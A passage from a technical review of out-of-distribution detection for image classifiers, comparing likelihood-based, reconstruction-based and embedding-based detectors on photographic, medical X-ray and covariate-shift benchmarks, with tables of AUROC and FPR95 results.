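Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, reach similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. For non-overlapping distributions over a finite set of images, learning is possible only if, for each pair of distributions, the family of scores includes one with an AUROC of 100%. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that one bound cover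 every case, and several of the negative results then become positive.

The theorems apply to whatever space the detector works in, whether pixels or embeddings. An encoder can make separate groups of images overlap, and it can never separate groups that overlap in pixel space. But it can widen a gap that was small compared with ordinary variation among the training images, which makes the gap easier to find with a limited number of training images.

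## Benchmark experiments on photographs with unseen classes

In most tests with unseen classes, researchers use one collection of photographs as ID data and a second, with classes absent from the first, as OOD data. They score every image and compute AUROC or FPR95. Because the classes are new, these tests measure detection of semantic shift.

### Generative models and house numbers

Until 2018, researchers widely expected generative models to recognise unfamiliar images even where classifiers were confidently wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) tested this with flows (including Glow), PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs of subjects such as dogs, trucks and horses, all three types of model assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Because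 all three failed, a quirk of one design could not explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues then concentrated on flows, which compute the likelihood exactly, so a bad approximation could not be the cause either.

*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) confirmed that likelihood is a poor guide to anomalies in large images. It advised against using PixelCNN++ and Glow as anomaly detectors until this problem was solved, and recommended simple safeguards, such as comparing the model with a Gaussian fitted to the same images.

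The likelihood ratio and the compression score described earlier mostly solved the house-number case, but new objects in ordinary photographs remained hard to detect. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues also detected the OOD images in several of the original hard cases, but not all.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes two corrections that need more computation. One trains several generative models and penalises an image when their likelihoods for it differ. The other fine-tunes the model on each new image and compares the image's likelihood before and after, so an agency with 10,000 tiles would need 10,000 short training runs.

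*The Signal in the Noise* instead proposes a method that uses a flow to turn each image into a noise vector. If the image is in-distribution, the vector's entries should look like independent draws from a Gaussian, and a goodness-of-fit test checks whether they do. The point (1, 1, …, 1) from the theory section would pass a typicality test because its length is exactly typical, but its identical entries don't look like random Gaussian draws.

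Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible detector when the OOD data are uniformly distributed. Random noise is uniformly distributed, and it was the only OOD dataset that plain likelihood detected well in Serrà and colleagues' experiments. Images of house numbers are far from uniform because they have smooth backgrounds and few colours.

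Better generative models have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihoods to held-out faces were poor detectors. As these likelihoods increased, the AUROC rose unevenly and eventually fell.

Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer trained to generate 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images. They used its training loss, which measures how well it removes noise, as the suspicion score. The score detected iNaturalist's plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. When they added noise to texture photographs and let the model remove it, the model often rebuilt them accurately, although it had never trained on them. Reconstruction detectors rely on the model rebuilding unfamiliar images poorly.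 The model works on a compressed version of each image, not on raw pixels, so the compression may contribute to the failure.

### What a classifier's embedding retains

The theory does not show how often a classifier's embedding loses the evidence that an image is unfamiliar. To measure this, Li and colleagues took two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They computed embeddings for ImageNet photographs and for three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist). Then they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID embeddings from OOD embeddings, and tested it on held-out images.

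The oracle learns from labelled examples of the images it must find, which no real detector has. Li and colleagues therefore treat its AUROC as a proxy for the best that any embedding-space detector could do, and the remaining error as irreducible. On the harder OOD datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate in-distribution from OOD images.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can only divide the embedding space with a flat boundary. If a cluster of OOD embeddings were inside a ring of ID clusters, no flat boundary could isolate it, but a nearest-neighbour detector could. However, a flat boundary can separate a great deal in an embedding with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

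A smaller experiment shows how a network can lose the evidence that an image belongs to an unseen class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. In a plot of the two feature directions with the most variation, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network had only needed to distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs share the features it used to do so.

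The design makes detection likely to fail, because dogs are the CIFAR-10 class most like cats and a network can separate three classes without learning much detail. Its one advantage over most benchmarks is that the dogs come from the same collection as the training images, so a detector cannot succeed by picking up differences in how two collections were resized or compressed.

A second source of error is the distance measure. Li and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis calculation using only the main directions of variation, found by analysing ID and OOD embeddings together. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and kept whichever number gave the highest AUROC, which produced the average gain of more than ten points mentioned earlier. For the vision transformers, this brought Mahalanobis distance almost level with the oracle, so the embeddings contained evidence that the ordinary distance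 did not capture.

For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also designed to discount unhelpful directions, but they identify those directions from ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection for the ResNets, but for the other networks they did about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

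Output-based detectors have these weaknesses too, along with some of their own. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a very small network, to tell cars from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The opposite error, low confidence on ID images, occurred with ImageNet photographs that show several objects and that human annotators had given more than one label. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

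Across 14 models and the three OOD datasets, a detector based on the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it missed about two thirds of the OOD images.

### Larger models and other repairs

Larger models trained on more varied images keep more of the evidence that an image belongs to an unseen class. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, from a ResNet-18 to the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the part of the error that they attribute to overlapping embeddings shrank very slowly, and it was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2. The best of six standard detectors always did worse than the oracle, and choosing the directions with knowledge of the OOD data closed much of that gap.

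Some of the apparent benefit of scale may come from models having already seen the test images. In a wider comparison of 54 models, detection improved roughly in line with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the large collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, were much better at detection on ImageNet-OOD, with hardly any gain in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of photographs from ImageNet-21K, so those models had already trained on images that were meant to be new to them.

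Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised class-probability score. The sum improved detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines two kinds of score, was no more consistent.

Another family of methods uses the model's uncertainty about its own weights, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. This uncertainty comes from limited training data, so it shrinks as the data grow. Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a classification layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks on top of a fixed network, fitting a distribution over possible weights instead of a single best setting. As the number of training images increased, detection worsened towards that of an ordinary classifier, so an operator who collected more labelled tiles would weaken such a detector.

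A more direct fix is to add a "none of the above" class and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

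Outlier exposure also trains on example outliers, but keeps the original classes. The network minimises

*L* = (classification loss on ID images) + α · (loss on outliers against a uniform target)

where the uniform target gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the network learns to answer "10% each" for every outlier. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The second used α = 0.5 and a collection of outlier photographs called TIN-597.

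Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the OOD datasets with new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs in the outlier collection. Li and colleagues also tested both networks on familiar objects from other collections, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images also fell.

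Both effects arise because a network that has learned to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images will also do so on a car in fog. A land-cover model would therefore give better warnings about missing classes but produce worse maps on hazy days.

### The best detector depends on the encoder

An operator who cannot retrain the network is limited to detectors that do not modify it. Janiak and colleagues compared such detectors on 21 pretrained vision transformers, with ImageNet as ID data. Of their OOD datasets, NINCO is the hardest to dispute, because its compilers checked that none of its photographs shows an ImageNet class. The table gives FPR95 on NINCO for three of the networks and the average over all 21. The last column averages over all 21 networks and five OOD datasets, including NINCO.

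| Detector | DINOv2 | BEiT v2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K | DeiT3, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 21 networks, NINCO | 21 networks, five OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 48.3% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Highest class score | 37.2% | 28.7% | 86.3% | 63.5% | 49.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 49.3% | 42.3% |
| ViM | 35.2% | 33.0% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 37.7% |
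| Mahalanobis | 42.4% | 47.5% | 43.2% | 46.5% | 40.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 44.5% | 36.4% | 42.3% | 45.0% | 37.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 57.7% | 33.9% | 40.7% | 42.8% | 38.3% |

With DINOv2, ViM is the best detector in the table and relative Mahalanobis distance is the worst, behind even the highest class probability. Averaged over the 21 networks, however, relative Mahalanobis distance is the best on NINCO, almost nine points ahead of ViM. An operator who chose a detector for DINOv2 from the averages alone would therefore have picked the worst one.

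The highest class score varies even more. It is the best detector with BEiT v2 and misses 86.3% of the NINCO images with DeiT3.

Relative Mahalanobis distance tends to help most with networks not fine-tuned on ImageNet. For example, it lowered FPR95 from 69.1% to 51.5% for EVA-02. DINOv2 is an exception, since the method raised its FPR95 from 42.4% to 57.7%.

Averaged over five datasets, ViM, Mahalanobis++ and relative Mahalanobis distance are within a point of each other, but averages don't show the large differences between datasets. Plain Mahalanobis distance with DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 1.4% on iNaturalist and 77.3% on SSB-hard, whose compilers chose classes that resemble ImageNet's.

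*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a similar problem with image-text encoders. It tested maximum concept matching, the detector that needs only class names, with CLIP and two newer encoders on many pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and concluded that rankings of such detectors do not transfer.

### The standard leaderboard

OpenOOD is the closest thing the field has to a common test. The second version, by Zhang and colleagues, extended it from small images to ImageNet and to large pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. Its public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers more than 35 methods and combinations of methods.

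Recent gains at the top of such rankings are small. *RankOOD* (2025), which introduces a detector based on how a classifier ranks the classes, compares 34 methods with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as ID data. Its own method ranks second on near OOD and third on far OOD when results are averaged over the three datasets. On TinyImageNet it has the best near-OOD results, with an AUROC half a point above the strongest competitor and an FPR95 4.3% lower. By comparison, switching networks while keeping the same detector often changes FPR95 by 20 points or more in Janiak and colleagues' table.

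Near OOD remains much harder than far OOD. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector for CLIP that compares each image with the names of the known classes and also with "negative" texts that name other things. Some of its AUROCs on OpenOOD are:

| ID photographs | Near OOD | AUROC | Far OOD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | Handwritten digits | 100.0% |
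| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | Handwritten digits | 99.97% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 84.2% | Textures | 96.7% |

This detector handles digits almost perfectly, so including them in an average makes a method look better than it would be on a new kind of animal or crop.

These comparisons provide little evidence about input-space detectors. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 others on OpenOOD, using three types of network on ImageNet. The 22 include Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, ViM, ReAct and the energy score, but no likelihood or reconstruction detector that works on pixels. The figures come partly from the leaderboard and partly from the papers that introduced each method, so some are results that inventors reported for their own detectors.

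### Pixels against embeddings on the same images

Jaziri and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They tested DISC, their detector that records many measures of difference along a diffusion model's denoising path, on the same images as Mahalanobis distance, ViM, energy and other detectors that use a classifier. DISC was clearly ahead with ImageNet as ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it was behind Mahalanobis distance by little more than the variation between repeated runs.

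Few of the OOD datasets in these experiments contain classes that the classifier had never seen. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, three of the five are CIFAR-10 photographs that were mirrored, partly blacked out, or changed by an adversarial attack, which shifts pixels slightly to mislead the classifier. With ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 photographs don't add new classes either, since ImageNet has its own classes for dogs and trucks. The handwritten digits and ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs of other objects, do contain new classes. DISC detected the digits far better than Mahalanobis distance did, but Mahalanobis distance was slightly ahead on ImageNet-O, which is much closer to the images a deployed camera would take.

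The classifiers in this comparison also seem weak. On ImageNet, the highest class probability and the energy score both averaged about 50%, which is no better than chance. The images were small, and such scores are poorly suited to detecting mirrored or corrupted photographs of familiar objects. A stronger encoder such as DINOv2 might have closed or reversed the gap, so the ImageNet result is better evidence for combining many measures than for preferring pixels to embeddings.

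Jaziri and colleagues expect that whether input space or embedding space works better depends on how the image has changed. An adversarial image is almost identical to the original in pixels but produces very different activations, while a few black pixels are obvious in the image but barely affect the embedding. For new classes, the better space may similarly depend on the class. The Diffusion Transformer did reasonably well on iNaturalist and failed on textures, whereas ViM's residual, computed from the embeddings of a BiT network, was strong on textures and weak on iNaturalist. Those results come from separate experiments with different networks, so they only suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

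### From a benchmark to a deployed model

Benchmark results often depend on tuning that an operator could not do. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that most detectors were developed and tuned on CIFAR and ImageNet. To compare them fairly on other benchmarks, including the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD, it retuned them for each one, using validation sets of both ID and OOD images where the benchmark provides them. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but an operator whose model will receive unknown images has no OOD validation set. Li and colleagues' experiment with directions also shows that settings chosen for one kind of unfamiliar image can worsen detection of another.

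Most benchmarks also take the ID and OOD images from different collections, which can differ in resolution, compression and framing as well as in their classes. In deployment, a new crop in a satellite image is captured by the same sensor and processed in the same way as the crops the model knows. A detector that partly relied on differences between collections would do worse on such images, and the test with cats and dogs suggests how low its AUROC might fall.

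Another reason for caution is that an encoder pretrained on photographs may have had no near-infrared band in its training data. A high score on NINCO doesn't show whether the encoder's embeddings separate flooded fields from dry ones.

The ID test images in these benchmarks come from the same collection as the training images. In deployment, images of known classes change with the season, the region and the sensor, and each of these changes can raise the number of false alarms even when no new class appears.

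## Experiments in which the conditions change but the classes do not

Under domain shift, every image still has a correct label among the classes the model knows, and researchers disagree about what a detector should do with such an image. Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from its scanner, then buys a new scanner. The next 1,000 X-rays are darker and grainier, and the network misreads 200 of them. Under the three rules researchers have proposed, the detector would flag all 1,000, none, or only the 200 misread X-rays.

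### All, none, or only the errors

The argument for flagging all 1,000 is that the change itself matters. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) notes that changed image statistics can be a sign of failing equipment, whichever network processes the image, and can make a network fail without warning. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the practice of counting all shifted images as OOD to Generalized ODIN, a detector from 2020. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a review, still lists changed lighting and weather among OOD inputs.

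In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue for flagging none. They say the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, so a detector that rejects shifted images of known classes works against the model it is meant to protect. In full-spectrum detection, the detector should accept known classes in any condition and flag only unseen classes. It would accept all 1,000 chest X-rays but flag an X-ray of a hand.

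Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, would flag the 200, because the purpose of a detector is to keep wrong predictions from being used. Under their rule, the detector should accept an image *x* with true label *y* if the deployed classifier *f* gives *f*(*x*) = *y*, and reject it otherwise. It should therefore also reject misclassified images from the old scanner and every image of an unseen class. The other two rules are special cases of this one. Flagging every shifted image is right if the classifier never misclassifies ID images and always misclassifies shifted ones. Accepting every image of a known class is right if the classifier is always correct on both.

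Model-specific labels also have drawbacks. Viviers and colleagues object that two networks would have different rejection criteria for the same data, and that the method doesn't help someone who only wants to check the imaging equipment. Retraining the network would also change which images count as OOD, so an AUROC measured before retraining would no longer apply.

When a classifier is mostly right, the F1 score can favour a detector that flags nothing. Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images, then report F1 on shifted images. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted images that the classifier got right) with recall (the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepted). Suppose the hospital's detector flags 300 of the 1,000 X-rays, including 150 of the 200 errors. It accepts 700, of which 650 are right, so precision is 93%,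 recall is 81% and F1 is 87%. A detector that flags nothing has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is higher, at 89%.

### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

Yang and colleagues measured how much worse detectors perform when shifted images of known classes count as ID. They trained the small LeNet-5 network on MNIST's handwritten digits. The standard test used MNIST digits as the ID images, and the full-spectrum test added 9,298 digits from USPS, another handwriting collection, and 26,032 photographs of house numbers. The table gives AUROCs for two OOD datasets. SEM is the detector the paper proposes.

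| Detector | Clothes, standard | Clothes, full-spectrum | CIFAR-10 photographs, standard | CIFAR-10 photographs, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 39.7% | 98.7% | 52.2% |
| ODIN | 99.7% | 38.5% | 99.3% | 51.2% |
| Energy | 99.9% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 51.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 60.4% | 99.3% | 68.0% |
| SEM | 95.0% | 80.2% | 94.2% | 69.3% |

All four established detectors were nearly perfect in the standard test. In the full-spectrum test, the three output-based detectors rated clothes as less likely to be OOD than digits more than half the time. The size of the drop in AUROC depends on the share of ID images that were shifted, here 78%, because the AUROC against a mixed ID set is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their shares. If both tests used the same network, the highest class probability must have had an AUROC of about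 23% for separating clothes from the shifted digits alone. For Mahalanobis distance, the same calculation gives about 49%, which is roughly chance.

The network had only seen white handwriting on black, so it may have misread many of the house numbers. Rejecting those images would be correct under Averly and Chao's definition. Yang and colleagues labelled images ID by class, whether or not the network classified them correctly, so part of the fall may reflect sensible rejections.

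SEM tries to cancel out the style of an image. It uses two sets of measurements from the same network. The first is the usual embedding *z*, which reflects both content and style. The second, *s*, consists of the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer, which mostly reflect style. SEM fits a mixture of Gaussians to each and computes

SEM(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) − log *p*(*s*)

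where a high score marks a familiar image. Suppose a photographed house number lowers log *p*(*z*) by 6 and log *p*(*s*) by 5 compared with an ordinary digit. Its score falls by only 1. If a shirt on a black background lowers log *p*(*z*) by 6 and log *p*(*s*) by 1, its score falls by 5. The formula has the same structure as the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, with style in the place of background. It relies on the assumption that style and content vary independently, which fails if, for example, one class mostly appears in one style.

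The subtraction accounts for only part of SEM's advantage. Averaged over the two near-OOD datasets, the AUROC was 87.3% with log *p*(*z*) alone and 88.5% with the subtraction. On far OOD, the subtraction raised it from 60.8% to 69.7%, but first-layer statistics alone reached 72.6%. SEM also includes ten epochs of fine-tuning. Without it, SEM averaged 83.0% on near OOD and 56.7% on far OOD, and an operator with a frozen network would be limited to those lower figures.

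In the standard test, where only ordinary MNIST digits counted as ID, log *p*(*s*) detected OOD images from first-layer statistics alone, with an AUROC of 99.9% for images of clothes and 100.0% for CIFAR-10 photographs, better than any other detector. These statistics contain little information about which object an image shows, so a high score on a benchmark of this kind may mean only that a detector is sensitive to style.

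Detectors differed less on photographs, in tests with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and similar ImageNet photographs counted as ID, near-OOD AUROCs ranged from 61.2% for ODIN to 75.7% for SEM, with Mahalanobis distance at 72.5%. Zhang and colleagues extended the full-spectrum test to ImageNet and found it significantly challenging for every current method. Training on altered copies of the images helped in both the standard and full-spectrum tests.

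### X-rays from other hospitals

Yang and colleagues also ran a medical version, training a ResNet-18 to recognise COVID-19 in about 4,900 chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank. The ID test images included 375 X-rays from two other sources, and the OOD images included CT scans, X-rays of hand bones and non-medical photographs. They measured detection performance by AUROC.

| Detector | CT scans | Bone X-rays | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
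|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 11.3% | 32.1% | 24.9% | 41.1% |
| ODIN | 26.6% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 13.1% | 77.8% | 99.9% | 45.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.2% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 77.1% |
| SEM | 99.5% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 52.5% |

Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs near 80% in every column, but its FPR95 was between 98% and 100% on all four datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it missed practically every CT scan. This would happen if about a fifth of the ID images scored as more suspicious than nearly all the OOD images, because the threshold would then have to lie among that fifth, above the OOD images. The X-rays from other hospitals are the most likely to be in this group.

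SEM detected the CT scans and bone X-rays far better but barely beat chance on CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that discounts differences in style may also discount the difference between a chest X-ray and a colour photograph. This error would be obvious to hospital staff, but an automated pipeline could miss it.

The test is also easier than a real change of hospital in some ways. CT scans differ from chest X-rays much more plainly than X-rays of an unfamiliar lung disease would, and ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, which needed OOD images for tuning, were tuned on 54 of the CT scans. All 375 outside X-rays show infected patients, so the test doesn't measure how the detectors handle healthy patients from elsewhere. Since all five detectors use the network's embedding or class scores, the experiment can't show whether a pixel-based detector would work better with a new scanner.

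### Pixel-based scores that react to harmless noise or reverse on smooth images

Viviers and colleagues tested pixel-based detectors on changed conditions and counted every shifted image as OOD. They trained generative models on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to the test photographs at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog, brightness changes and JPEG compression.

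They used three scores with Glow. One was the likelihood. Another was the length of the likelihood's gradient, ‖∇ log *p*(*x*)‖, which measures how quickly the likelihood changes when the pixels change slightly. The third, Normalized Score Distance (NSD), combines the two:

NSD(*x*) = |log *p*(*x*) − μ_L| / σ_L + | ‖∇ log *p*(*x*)‖ − μ_T | / σ_T

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from ID images. The first term applies the typicality idea of Nalisnick and colleagues to a single image, in units of standard deviations. An ordinary image might lie 0.8 standard deviations from each mean, for an NSD of 1.6. A blurred image that lies 2 standard deviations above the mean likelihood and 1.5 above the mean gradient length would have an NSD of 3.5, but likelihood alone would rank it as more in-distribution than a typical ID image.

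Viviers and colleagues also designed CovariateFlow, a flow that models only fine detail. It smooths the image with a Gaussian filter to get *x*_L, subtracts *x*_L from the original to get the detail *x*_H = *x* − *x*_L, and estimates log *p*(*x*_H | *x*_L). The idea is that a change of camera or lighting affects the detail expected at a given brightness, regardless of the object shown. They also compared a diffusion detector that measures reconstruction error. Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC at the weakest and the strongest corruption.

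| Score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast | Average, all 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 100% to 100% | 44.3% to 5.2% | 39.2% to 2.2% | 57.7% |
| Glow, gradient length | 0.0% to 0.5% | 55.4% to 85.5% | 60.4% to 91.2% | 41.6% |
| Glow, NSD | 100% to 100% | 48.7% to 82.0% | 49.6% to 91.0% | 69.3% |
| CovariateFlow, NSD | 99.5% to 99.8% | 50.1% to 89.4% | 55.3% to 95.9% | 74.9% |
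| Diffusion, pixel error and LPIPS | 75.6% to 99.6% | 48.7% to 95.1% | 48.2% to 45.0% | 67.5% |

Glow's likelihood, a pixel-based score, reacts to harmless changes. It separated photographs with even the weakest noise from clean ones with an AUROC of 100%. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean images would flag practically every noisy one, including those that a classifier still classifies correctly. If a classifier were 80% accurate on images from a slightly grainy camera, four fifths of the alarms on those images would be false under Averly and Chao's definition. Viviers and colleagues did not pair their detectors with a classifier, so the real share is unknown.

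Although it is pixel-based, the diffusion detector barely responded to changes in brightness or JPEG compression. Its AUROC was 52.3% for the weakest change in brightness and 50.4% for the strongest, and for JPEG compression it rose only from 54.5% to 59.0%. This tolerance would suit full-spectrum detection but would not help an engineer detect a miscalibrated camera. The same diffusion model also detected different corruptions at different noise settings. With a low setting (20 of 1,000 steps) and both measures of difference, it detected strong noise almost perfectly. With a higher setting (150 steps) and LPIPS alone, it reached 98.8% on strong blur but only 73.5% on strong noise.

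The other failure of pixel-based methods is a reversed score. Blur and reduced contrast make a picture smoother, and Glow's likelihood increased with the strength of the corruption, so the most corrupted pictures scored as the most familiar. The gradient length failed in the opposite direction, detecting blur but scoring noisy pictures as more ordinary than clean ones. Le Bellier and Audebert's autoencoder gave similarly reversed scores on flood images.

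NSD fixes much of this by counting any deviation from the usual value, in either direction. But it discards the signs of the deviations, which distinguish the corruptions. A noisy image has a low likelihood and a short gradient, while a blurred one has a high likelihood and a long gradient. An operator who kept the two terms separate, with their signs, could probably tell a noisy sensor from an unfocused lens.

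Averages also depend on which corruptions a benchmark includes. On ImageNet200-C, a similar test with 15 corruptions and fewer kinds of noise, Glow's likelihood had an average AUROC of only 36.2%, while CovariateFlow with NSD had 72.3%, close to its CIFAR-10 result. Viviers and colleagues recommend plain likelihood if an operator expects only noise, and CovariateFlow with NSD if the kind of change is unknown. NSD needs a backward pass through the model for every image to compute the gradient.

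Newer models still have these weaknesses. In 2026 tests by Jaziri and colleagues, a diffusion model's pixel error could not detect a black patch. Combining measures makes complete failure less likely, as it does for NSD, but it also makes a detector react to more harmless changes.

### Embeddings that stay silent, and embeddings that move for no reason

As Jaziri and colleagues point out, a detector that uses a network's embedding can't detect a shift if the network has learned to ignore the features that the shift alters. This is often harmless, because the label doesn't change if the embedding doesn't. Accuracy can fall without an alarm only if the shift moves an image's embedding to where embeddings of another class normally lie. For example, blur might remove the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, so that the blurred cat's embedding lies among those of dogs. The network would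 then mislabel the cat, and the detector would miss the shift because the embedding is close to a known class.

None of these experiments reports both an embedding-space score and the classifier's accuracy on the same shifted images, so none measures this failure directly under changed conditions. The closest measured case involves a new class. Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks necessarily misclassified every dog, and Mahalanobis distance barely detected the dogs.

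Averly and Chao found that errors on shifted images were easier to detect with more robust classifiers, meaning those that classified more of the shifted images correctly. A weaker classifier would then make more errors, and those errors would be harder to detect. This is worrying for a small hospital that trains a network on a few thousand images.

An embedding can also move when the prediction remains correct. The digit and X-ray experiments give the best evidence that embeddings move under changed conditions, since the Mahalanobis distance was larger for many shifted images of known classes than for images of unseen classes. They do not show how many of those shifted images the network classified correctly. Averly and Chao note that the number can be large. When the shift is small, as in ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs of ImageNet's classes, a classifier will still label many images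 correctly, and a robust classifier gets a decent share right even on sketches.

*ImageNet-OOD*, which used larger networks and photographs, reports that every detector it tested gave corrupted ImageNet photographs lower (more suspicious) scores than photographs of unseen classes. Jaziri and colleagues found nearly the reverse order with CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis distance, energy and SHE scores all placed mirrored and adversarially altered photographs closer to the ID images than butterflies and handwritten digits. The two results are compatible because a strongly corrupted photograph can lie further from the ID images in embedding space than a photograph of a closely related new class, while a mildly altered one lies closer than an image of a very different class.

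In both studies, the scores for changed conditions and for new classes overlap. Jaziri and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any single score there are two different distributions, neither of them the training distribution, that produce exactly the same scores. A threshold on one score therefore can't be relied on to accept images from a new scanner and flag a new disease. Adding example outliers to the training data does not help, since in Li and colleagues' experiment it lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs of familiar classes.

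It is unclear how much these embedding failures affect the strongest recent encoders. Zhang and colleagues included CLIP and DINOv2 in their benchmark, but those encoders date from 2021 and 2023. Janiak and colleagues compared 21 vision transformers in 2026, but they tested unseen classes, and a good result there does not show that an encoder handles images from a new camera. Larger and more varied training data should make predictions more robust. More of the alarms about changed conditions would then be false, unless the embeddings became equally stable.

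### The best detector changes with the shift

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, showed that rankings of detectors depend on the data, although their tests used unseen classes rather than changed conditions. They trained ResNet-34 networks on three datasets and paired these with seven OOD datasets, which gave 16 usable pairs. No method performed best on all of them. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks were trained on all their training images, but on only 3 when they were trained on a tenth of the images.

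Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. Embeddings from a standard ResNet-34 have 512 dimensions, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. Their alternative for small datasets averages the squared distances from a new image to stored images of each class and needs no covariance matrix. It beat Mahalanobis distance on 10 of the 16 pairs with little data, but on only 4 with full data. A hospital with few X-rays could therefore be misled by a ranking from a large benchmark, even before its scanner changes.

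They also built two artificial datasets of points in a plane to show that neither family of detectors is better in general. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. Distance to the nearest training point detects them with an AUROC of 100%, while the highest class probability has an AUROC of 0%, because the classifier is most confident far from the boundary. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points, and class probability reaches 100% while distance reaches 32.5%.

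Later studies extended this finding to changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues found no single winner across their datasets. In the X-ray test, the energy score detected handwritten digits almost perfectly but did worse than chance on CT scans. Averly and Chao tested detectors with ImageNet classifiers on three targets: images of unseen classes, shifted images that the classifier gets wrong, and ID images that it gets wrong. The best detector depended on the target and could also depend on the classifier. For both kinds of error, the highest class probability, the oldest and simplest baseline, often outperformed more advanced methods. However, it performed badly in the full-spectrum tests, where the goal was to ignore changed conditions. An operator therefore has to decide whether alarms should mark new classes or wrong answers before choosing a detector.

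## Satellite experiments that compare both approaches directly

On photographs, the best detector depends on the encoder and the kind of shift, and few studies test pixel-based and embedding-based detectors side by side. For satellite images, the main comparison is still Le Bellier and Audebert's 2024 study. They trained diffusion models, autoencoders and segmentation networks on images taken before floods, then tested which scores could pick out images taken after a flood or in a different region. Their own pixel-based detector, ODEED, did best on floods, while an embedding-space detector did best on the change of region.

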